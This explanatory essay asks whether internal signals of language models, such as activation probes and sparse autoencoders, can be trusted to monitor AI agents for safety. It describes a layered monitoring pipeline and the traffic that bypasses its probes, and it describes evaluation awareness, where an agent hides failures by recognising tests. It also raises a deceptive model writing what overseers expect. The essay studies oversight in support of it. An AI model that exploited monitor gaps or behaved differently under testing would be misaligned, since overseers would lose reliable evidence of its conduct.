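# Can the Internal Signals of Large Language Models Be Trusted for Safety Monitoring?

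## What can be seen inside a language model, and why is it still called a black box?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It makes each prediction by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, all of which can be saved by whoever runs the model. Internal signals are measurements of those numbers. Safety researchers hope to use them to notice when a model is deceiving its users or breaking its instructions, even when its text looks innocent.

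Language models need monitoring because developers now deploy them as agents that browse the internet, run code and work through long tasks with little supervision. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publication *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In the typical arrangement, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier model acts as a text monitor, reviewing another model's actions and the reasoning text that model writes while planning them. An activation monitor works on the model's internal numbers instead. Following one prompt through a model shows what such a monitor has to work with.

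### From prompt to prediction

The models discussed here are transformers, a neural-network design that dates from 2017. Given the prompt "Rome is the capital of", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the five words is one token. The model then looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. At this stage, the row for "Rome" is the same regardless of the rest of the prompt.

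The length of a row depends on the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers that represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The prompt therefore enters Gaperon's first layer as five lists, one per token. Each list is called the token's hidden state, or activation, and it changes from layer to layer.

Each layer changes the hidden states in two steps. The first is attention, which lets one token's state draw on the states of others. A layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head compares hidden states to compute weights over the tokens up to and including that position. The weights sum to one. At "of", a head might put 0.6 on "Rome", 0.3 on "capital" and share the remaining 0.1 among the other three tokens. The head then transforms each token's state with a matrix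 specific to that head, scales each result by the token's weight and adds the results together. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from one token to another. It also distinguishes the attention weights, which determine which tokens contribute, from a separate set of matrices that determines what part of each token's state is moved.

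Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The state at "Rome" therefore cannot contain information from "capital", which comes later, and only the state at "of", the last word, can draw on the whole prompt. For that reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* treats the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

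The second step is a feed-forward network, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and multiplies the output by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the numbers produced by the non-linear function neuron activations.

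Neither step overwrites the hidden state. Both add to it, as the compact notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes plain:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the hidden state of one token after layer $\ell$, and each $\Delta$ is the list of numbers that one of the two steps adds. This running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original row from the lookup table plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite numbers.

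After the last layer, the model takes the final state at "of", rescales it, and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three entries, with scores of 5 for "Italy", 3 for "the" and 1 for "France", the probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and starts again.

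An engineer with full access can record the tokens, each token's hidden state before and after every layer, every head's attention weights, every neuron activation, and the final scores and probabilities. Even for five tokens in Gaperon, the hidden states at the start and after each of the 32 layers alone come to 675,840 numbers.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text one token at a time, by the procedure just described, and each token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that models that "think" in human language offer an opportunity for oversight, because a monitor can search their reasoning for an intent to misbehave. A chain of thought is still text, so it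 belongs with the material that a text monitor reads, even though it can look like a view of the inside of the model.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People who call a language model a black box may be complaining about either of two things, one of which is a lack of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way, following the literature on software testing. An auditor with black-box access can write inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set in training, which stay the same from prompt to prompt), its activations, its gradients (which show how the output would respond to small changes in these numbers) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing only the output probabilities.

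A member of the public using a commercial chatbot has black-box access to the model, while an engineer at the company that built it has white-box access. The company can choose to give outsiders white-box access by sharing the weights. It can also grant what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets outsiders run any analysis they like on the model but not copy it.

The other complaint is a lack of understanding, which more access doesn't fix, because even engineers with full access have this problem. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, the person with the computer can see the neurons, the connections between them and which neurons activate when the model answers a question, yet nobody knows how the result works, because developers grow these models by training instead of building them part by part. No programmer wrote an instruction to favour "Italy" after a mention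 of Rome. Training adjusted the weights until the model's predictions improved, and nobody labelled them.

One reason engineers can't simply read the numbers is that individual neurons don't generally correspond to individual concepts. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers first looked for such a mapping but soon gave up on finding a general one. Combinations of neurons seemed more promising. In the blog's toy example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so looking at neuron 1 alone can't distinguish "cat" from "chair".

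The residual stream is also hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate its whole coordinate system, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The design therefore gives no single number in a hidden state a meaning by itself. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about a hundred neurons for each number available to carry their results forward.

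A system is opaque when people have no usable account of how its internal steps produce its output, even if engineers can record every step. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) presents the monitoring of written reasoning as a way to stop treating advanced AI as an impenetrable "black box". The Forum is an association of AI developers whose members hold the weights of their own models, so "black box" presumably refers here to opacity rather than a lack of access. The dispute about internal signals is also about opacity. Collecting the signals requires access to the model, and the open question is what someone who has collected them can justifiably conclude.

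### Signals and interventions

Researchers don't have a full account of the computation, but they can try to measure particular parts of it. Attention weights are the most direct example, since the model already computes them. A researcher can shade the words of the prompt by these weights and see that a certain head drew mostly on "Rome" when the model processed "of", though this may not be the reason for the model's answer.

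A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state, such as whether the text is about cats or whether the model is lying. Astral Codex Ten explains the simplest kind using a model with three neurons. If the average state over many passages about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35], that list defines a direction, and the probe measures how closely a new state points the same way.

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to take in another model's hidden state and describe it in words. A recent type, the natural language autoencoder, generates hundreds of tokens to interpret a single activation, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*.

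All of these are observations, and an observation can pick up something that plays no part in the model's behaviour. To test whether behaviour depends on an internal state, researchers intervene by changing the state partway through a run, letting the remaining layers compute from the altered numbers, and comparing the new prediction with the old one.

In the crudest intervention, a researcher removes a component, such as one attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many other prompts. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the average has an advantage, because zeros can put the later layers in conditions that never arise in normal use.

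In activation patching, a more delicate method, a researcher copies a state from one run of the model into another. For example, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is the capital of", saves the output of one component, and substitutes it for that component's output during a run on "Rome is the capital of". In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, a swap like this changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France", which is evidence that the component carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

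Researchers can also add a steering vector to the hidden state. This is a fixed list of numbers that they associate with some concept, and they check whether adding it shifts the output accordingly. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses this technique to test models for bias by changing the internal state, whereas a conventional audit changes only the wording of the input.

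### Scoring a monitor

To compare monitors that give every case a number, we need a common scale. Suppose a probe scores five conversations, where a higher score means more suspicion. The three unsafe conversations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.1.

The most common summary of a monitor's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three unsafe cases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two safe cases score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one unsafe and one safe case. The unsafe case scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect monitor would reach 1, and random guessing would average 0.5.

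An alarm also needs a threshold, the score above which it goes off. The detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags at a given threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags two of the three unsafe conversations and neither of the safe ones, so its detection rate is 67% and its false-alarm rate is zero. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags all three unsafe conversations but also one of the two safe ones, which raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 50%.

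The AUROC stays at 0.83 throughout because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the probe halved every score, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but an alarm set at 0.5 would never go off.

### What it means to trust a signal

The better threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system for its own agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activation probes do the first screening, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible even if they raise some false alarms. A false alarm at this stage does little harm because it only sends the case to a second model, which reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If that model also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over. The same false-alarm rate could be unacceptable if each alarm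 shut down a customer's work.

Trusting a signal here means relying on it for a stated decision and having good grounds to do so. The claim has to include the decision because grounds that are sufficient for one use may not be for another. OpenAI, for example, limits its reliance on its own probes. It sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes for review, in case they missed something. Its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and its internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the model that reads the text.

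## Does opacity by itself make a model untrustworthy?

Suppose a company tests a coding agent on 3,000 tasks, and the agent never deletes a file that its instructions protect. The company now wants to let the agent work on its customers' computers, although nobody can say how the agent's weights lead it to keep one file and delete another. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem with computer simulations, whose results scientists accept without being able to check every step. The case against relying on the agent runs as follows:

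1. Relying on a system in a new case is justified only if there are grounds to expect it to behave well in that case.
2. If the system is opaque, its mechanism cannot provide those grounds.
3. Tests provide grounds only for the cases tested.
4. Nothing else provides such grounds.
5. Therefore, relying on an opaque system outside the tested cases is unjustified.

People often leave premise 4 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A structural engineer can avoid the conclusion because premise 2 doesn't apply to bridges. She can calculate a new bridge's load capacity from its materials and design before anyone drives across it. The company has no comparable calculation for its agent. Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, so the debate concerns the other three.

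### What is opaque, and to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced epistemic opacity to the debate about simulations. According to *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021), Humphreys wrote in 2004 that simulations are opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps between the initial and final states. His 2009 definition is more general. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes this knowledge impossible.

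Beisbart objects that it's unclear which elements are relevant. One can divide a climate simulation into a few large steps, each of which gives the state of the climate at one moment. Scientists know the results of these steps from the output, so the simulation isn't opaque when divided this way. One can also divide it into single additions. Nobody knows all of these, but it's doubtful that every addition is relevant.

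Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make the definition more precise by treating the process as a justification for its result. The process is opaque to people who lack access to all the steps of this justification and can't survey them (check them in a finite time). An engineer who saves every hidden state of a language model has access to the steps, but can't check them all by hand.

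Checking the individual steps of the computation would not help much anyway. According to Beisbart, a simulation's steps are correct if they give an approximate solution to the equations the scientists meant to solve. A language model has no equation whose solution is good behaviour, so someone who verified every multiplication would know that the arithmetic was correct, but not why the agent deleted a file. Beisbart's own definition of opacity suits this problem better. He calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Because this is a matter of degree, a partly understood mechanism might provide some of the grounds that premise 2 rules out.

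Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, shows where partial understanding could come from. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

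A person can have any one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data. Scientists who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss this error, because it occurs only in a particular run of the program.

Engineers who can record every step of a language model's computation have a great deal of run transparency, but they lack functional transparency because they don't know the algorithm that training produced.

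Premise 2 is therefore too broad. Suppose the coding agent deletes a protected file, and the company finds from the log that a software fault had cut the relevant instruction from the agent's prompt. The company can fix the fault and have better grounds for relying on the agent, without learning anything new about the weights.

### What people want from interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, finds that researchers also use "interpretable" in several senses. Some mean that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability. Others mean decomposability, where every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Some apply the term to the training algorithm and want assurances such as a proof that it will settle on a unique solution. Others mean that the model's decisions can be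 explained post hoc, which gives useful information about a decision without necessarily revealing how the model reached it.

These senses of interpretability can conflict with the common opinion that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are easy to understand. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to simulate than a small neural network.

"Trust" is similarly ambiguous. Lipton argues that if it only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. People ask for interpretability when the usual test scores leave out something that matters in real use.

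His example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, which was accurate because they received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed that treatment, patients with asthma would have received less of it, and their risk would have risen. Testing the model on past records would not have revealed this problem, because the patients with asthma in those records had received the more aggressive treatment.

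An understandable model might have revealed the problem, but so might a trial in which doctors used the predictions. Opacity matters in this case because it hides a difference between the test and the intended use.

### Replacing the opaque model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would rather avoid the problem by not using opaque models at all where the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learning algorithm produced a short list of rules that was about as accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

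- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

A judge can see at a glance that these rules ignore the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin is also sceptical of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler model. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user can't tell which ones. Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

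Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. She therefore considers a rule that would prohibit black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

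Rudin's case is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of arrests. Nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or answer questions in ordinary language as well as a large language model. Under her rule, a company could not use a language model to approve loans if a simple scorecard did just as well, but it could still use its coding agent. For tasks like coding, the company needs another way to establish that the model is reliable.

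### Reliance on tests

Doctors have often had good reason to rely on treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it works. Doctors have also sometimes gone wrong by relying on a plausible mechanism. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

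The comparison is an attack on premise 3, because doctors use trials to justify treating patients who weren't in them. Statistics explains why this can be reasonable. Suppose the company's 3,000 test tasks are a random sample of the tasks its customers will set, and let $p$ be the share of all such tasks in which the agent wrongly deletes a file. The probability of seeing no wrong deletions in the tests is

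$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

This is about 5% when $p$ is one in a thousand, and lower when $p$ is higher. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, without knowing how the agent works. A rate of one in a thousand may still be too high, since an agent doing 100,000 tasks a day would wrongly delete files in about 100 of them.

Some authors conclude that demanding interpretability in medicine can lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice", and defends interpretability partly on the grounds that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box. This argument is about how well people and machines work together. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens cooperation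 between clinicians and machines or makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises to new cases. Only generalisation matters for premise 3.

Durán and Formanek offer a broader theory of when people can trust a computation that they can't check step by step. They call it computational reliabilism, and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. When a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, which isn't true when an unreliable machine makes one by luck. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can likewise be justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation, even if nobody can follow all its steps.

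They agree with premise 2 that inspecting the steps can't establish reliability. Instead, they look for evidence outside the computation, and so reject premises 3 and 4. They name four sources of such evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists check whether differently constructed models give the same result. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The first represented individual people and their contacts, while the second divided the population into geographical cells.
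- **A history of successful and unsuccessful use.**
- **Expert knowledge**, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

Most of this evidence is weaker for language models. Verification can't show that a model behaves well if no equation defines good behaviour. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they were trained on much the same text, since they may share mistakes. A track record applies to a particular version of a model, and developers may replace that version within months. This leaves validation, which for the coding agent mostly means testing it.

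Durán and Formanek also say that a process that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in another, other things being equal, if the two situations are *similar*. The calculation for the coding agent relied on the same condition by treating the test tasks as a random sample of customers' tasks. Computational reliabilism gives a good reason to reject premise 3 as a general claim, but it doesn't justify relying on the agent in situations unlike the ones the company tested.

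### Are people any less opaque?

Another reply is that the argument would also rule out trusting people. An employer can't inspect a new accountant's brain, and when the accountant explains a decision, the explanation may be a rationalisation. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has similar problems. They worry that regulators overestimate how transparent people are and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard.

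If it's reasonable to rely on the accountant, at least one premise must be false, though the comparison doesn't show which. Zerilli and colleagues' proposal is most naturally read as a denial of premise 4. They want explanations of algorithmic decisions to refer to beliefs and goals, as people's explanations to each other do, rather than to a tool's internal design. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. If such explanations help people predict a system's behaviour, they also provide grounds for relying on it. But Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

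Some psychologists have made a similar case against stricter standards for algorithms that are more accurate than people. The Psychologist replies that this case depends on the algorithms being more accurate, and that developers need to provide clear evidence of this in each field.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but argues that what matters is what the hidden processes might lead to. In Hill's view, human decision-making is opaque in much the same way for everyone and has long been stable. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, so their hidden processes could produce decisions that no human would make. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, for two kinds of situation.

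Hill's point helps explain why people accept short tests of other people. A driving test takes less than an hour, but a new driver may keep the licence for decades. Examiners can extrapolate this far because new drivers resemble the millions who came before them. A new language model has no comparable population of predecessors, so its developer needs more direct evidence.

Hill is less convincing when he describes people's hidden processes as safe. Accountants sometimes steal, so careful employers audit the books and require a second signature for large payments. A consistent standard would allow a company to rely on an opaque agent but require it to keep checking the agent's work.

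### When a model recognises a test

The hardest case for the reliabilist is a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed, but repeating the same laboratory tests would never have shown how much they polluted on the road.

A language model might also pick up on signs that a task is artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Suppose the coding agent wrongly deletes files in a share $q$ of the tasks that it treats as real, but never in those it treats as tests. Suppose also that it recognises a share $r$ of the tests and never mistakes a real task for a test. The failure rate that the company observes in testing is then

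$$(1-r)\,q$$

while the failure rate in use is $q$. If $q$ is 1% and the agent recognises 90% of tests, the company will observe a failure rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. If the agent recognises every test, the company will see no failures at all, however many tests it runs. A larger set of similar tests only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

This supports the claim that tests alone can't justify relying on a system that may distinguish them from real use and act on the difference. That claim is too narrow to restore the original argument, because premise 3 was about all tests of all opaque systems. To get better evidence, the company could build tests from real customer tasks so that they are harder to recognise, or review a random sample of the agent's actual work. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cars by measuring their emissions on ordinary roads, without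 having to understand the software.

However, checking real use can only reveal failures that have already begun. The company can accept this risk if it keeps backups of every file, but not if a single failure would cause irreversible harm, because the evidence would come too late to prevent it.

Opacity by itself doesn't make a model untrustworthy. It becomes a serious obstacle to trust when tests may not resemble actual use and failures would be too harmful for the company to rely on learning from them. Information from inside the model could be especially valuable then.

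### One hazard or the whole mechanism

That information doesn't have to be a full account of how the model works. A doctor can act on a patient's high temperature without knowing how the infection raised it. Similarly, the company might find an internal signal that reliably appears before the agent deletes a protected file. It would then have grounds for letting the agent work on new tasks while monitoring for that signal, even if it didn't understand the rest of the computation. A signal that the agent classifies a task as a test would also be useful, because the company could use it to estimate $r$ and correct its test results.

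Creel makes the general point that one form of transparency can be enough for a particular goal. But there must still be reasons to think the signal is reliable. Durán and Formanek say that a researcher who considers a checking method reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. In their example, scientists can't trust the results of a simulation that starts from a random distribution if the random-number generator is faulty. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

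The same applies to a monitor that reads a model's activations. If its developers tested it only on artificial examples of deception, its track record covers only those examples, and they still need a reason to think real deception would look similar inside the model. Rudin's warning about explanations is also relevant, since a signal can closely track a model's behaviour without helping to produce it.

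Still, it is easier to collect evidence about one signal and one hazard than to explain an entire model. Developers can compare the signal with known cases of the hazard, measure how often it misses them, and decide whether those errors are acceptable for the decision at hand. But the signal covers only the hazard they chose. A perfect alarm for file deletion would not go off if the agent copied a customer's passwords. A full explanation of how the model works could in principle reveal both dangers, including one that nobody had thought to look for.

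## Can researchers explain enough of a model to show that it is safe?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained model in full by breaking it into parts that people can understand and working out how those parts produce its behaviour. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that this research is urgent because it is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The usual reasoning is that a capable deceptive model could write whatever its overseers hope to read, but disguising the computation behind the text would be much harder.

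To show that a model is safe by explaining it, researchers have to find parts that people can understand and then determine how much of the model those parts leave out.

### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model because many respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's interpretability team calls this polysemanticity in its Transformer Circuits Thread. The standard explanation is superposition. As *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) summarises it, researchers think that transformers represent features, such as "this text is about cats", as directions in the space of hidden states, and that a model has many more features than neurons.

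In the toy example, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 100 neurons form 4,950, so a model that uses pairs can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. However, different sets of concepts can activate the same neurons. Suppose a model with four neurons uses 1 and 2 for "cat", 3 and 4 for "piano", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 4 for "rain". A text about a cat and a piano activates all four neurons, and so does a text about a chair and rain. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

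In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this explanation, claiming that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that about 7% have two main functions.

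Mowshowitz considers the work an important update but thinks some of the excitement about it went too far. He warns that the 90% can't be compared directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Even if the estimate is correct, it leaves a lot unexplained. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 3% is 60,000 poles. Knowing each neuron's main function also wouldn't explain how the neurons work together.

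### How a sparse autoencoder separates the mixture

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the features from the mixture. Their main tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on a large collection of hidden states from the model they want to study. It rewrites each hidden state as a sum:

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

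- $x$ is the hidden state, a list of $n$ numbers.
- $m$ is the number of features in the autoencoder's dictionary, usually much larger than $n$.
- $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a list of $n$ numbers that stays the same for every input.
- $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active in this hidden state. It is zero for most features.
- $b$ is a fixed list of $n$ numbers that the autoencoder adds every time.
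- $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, which is whatever the rest of the sum fails to capture.

Many presentations leave out the last term, the error, and write the sum as an approximation. *From What to How* (2025) includes the error when it applies the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

Training rewards the autoencoder for making the error small while using few features. A common way to do this is to minimise

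$$\lVert \varepsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |f_i(x)|$$

where the first term is the squared size of the error and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features. Another way, which *From What to How* uses, is to keep only the $k$ most active features and set the others to zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most.

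Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 1, 0) for "cat", (1, 0, 1) for "chair" and (0, 1, 1) for "bread", and $b$ is zero. The hidden state is (2.1, 1, 1). Setting "cat" and "chair" to 1 and "bread" to 0 gives (2, 1, 1), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0, 0).

That 0.1 might be noise, or it might be a weak signal of a concept that isn't in the dictionary. The model's later layers receive the original hidden state, including the error, so they can use information that an auditor who reads only the features would never see.

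### Do the features help with a practical task?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested whether autoencoder features are useful by using them to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They compared classifiers built on these features with an ordinary probe trained directly on the hidden state. They expected the features to do better under distribution shift, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

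The team took hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The team also made harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words they contained. It used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for a test under distribution shift, which drew on other datasets, two jailbreaks absent from training, and new innocent tasks such as listing synonyms.

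The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 in validation and 0.999 under distribution shift. Classifiers using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Those using about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the probe under distribution shift. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

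To test what the reconstruction error contained, Smith and colleagues also trained one probe on the original hidden states and another on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which omit the error. Using the reconstructions lowered performance by 0.0018 on new prompts similar to the training data and by 0.048 on prompts that differed from that data. The error therefore contained some information about harmful intent.

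The comparison favoured the probe in one way. While examining the autoencoder's features, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. Without the autoencoder, the probe might have learned to rely on them.

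Similar results have appeared on other tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers based on autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve performance. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in the data. The two papers aren't fully independent because they share authors, including Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found ordinary probes better at detecting deceptive behaviour, while a team at Anthropic found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse.

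These results should worry anyone who hoped to certify a model by reading its features, because the features missed part of a signal that a much simpler method picked up. The features may still be meaningful. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly with a small number of features.

### Is there one correct set of features?

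A safety argument also needs some evidence that the features are units the model itself uses, not just a convenient summary of its numbers. A good reconstruction can't provide this, as the cat and chair example shows. Suppose another dictionary also contains "cat on a chair", with the direction (2, 1, 1). It reconstructs the state equally well with one active feature instead of two. Training would favour this description because it is sparser, even if the model's later layers process "cat" and "chair" separately.

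Astral Codex Ten recounts that teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that features that had seemed clear looked much vaguer on closer inspection. For example, a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

Researchers usually can't check whether an autoencoder's dictionary is correct because nobody knows a language model's true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. An auditor who saw only the 71% figure could badly overestimate how many of the true features the autoencoder had found.

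Artificial data may be harder or easier to decompose than a real model's hidden states, so the 7–9% isn't a reliable estimate for language models. But the experiment shows that a reconstruction score can't replace a count of the features found.

Another common score measures how well people's or models' descriptions of features predict when those features are active. In the automated version, which Smith and colleagues explain, a language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly, weakly or not at all active, and writes a description of what activates it. Using only this description, the model then predicts how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

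Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Automated scores for the feature descriptions did not distinguish these models from trained ones. This can happen because the text itself has structure. Even an untrained model converts the token "cat" to the same row of numbers every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "cat", and a language model can describe that feature accurately. A high score therefore shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that training created the feature or that the model uses it.

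Researchers even disagree about which features are mistakes. Some features are active on more than 10% of all tokens, and a few on more than half. Smith and colleagues found that these often seemed impossible to interpret, and changed the training penalty to get rid of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues that they reflect real properties of the model, such as a token's position in the text. If so, removing them might make an autoencoder look tidier but describe the model less completely.

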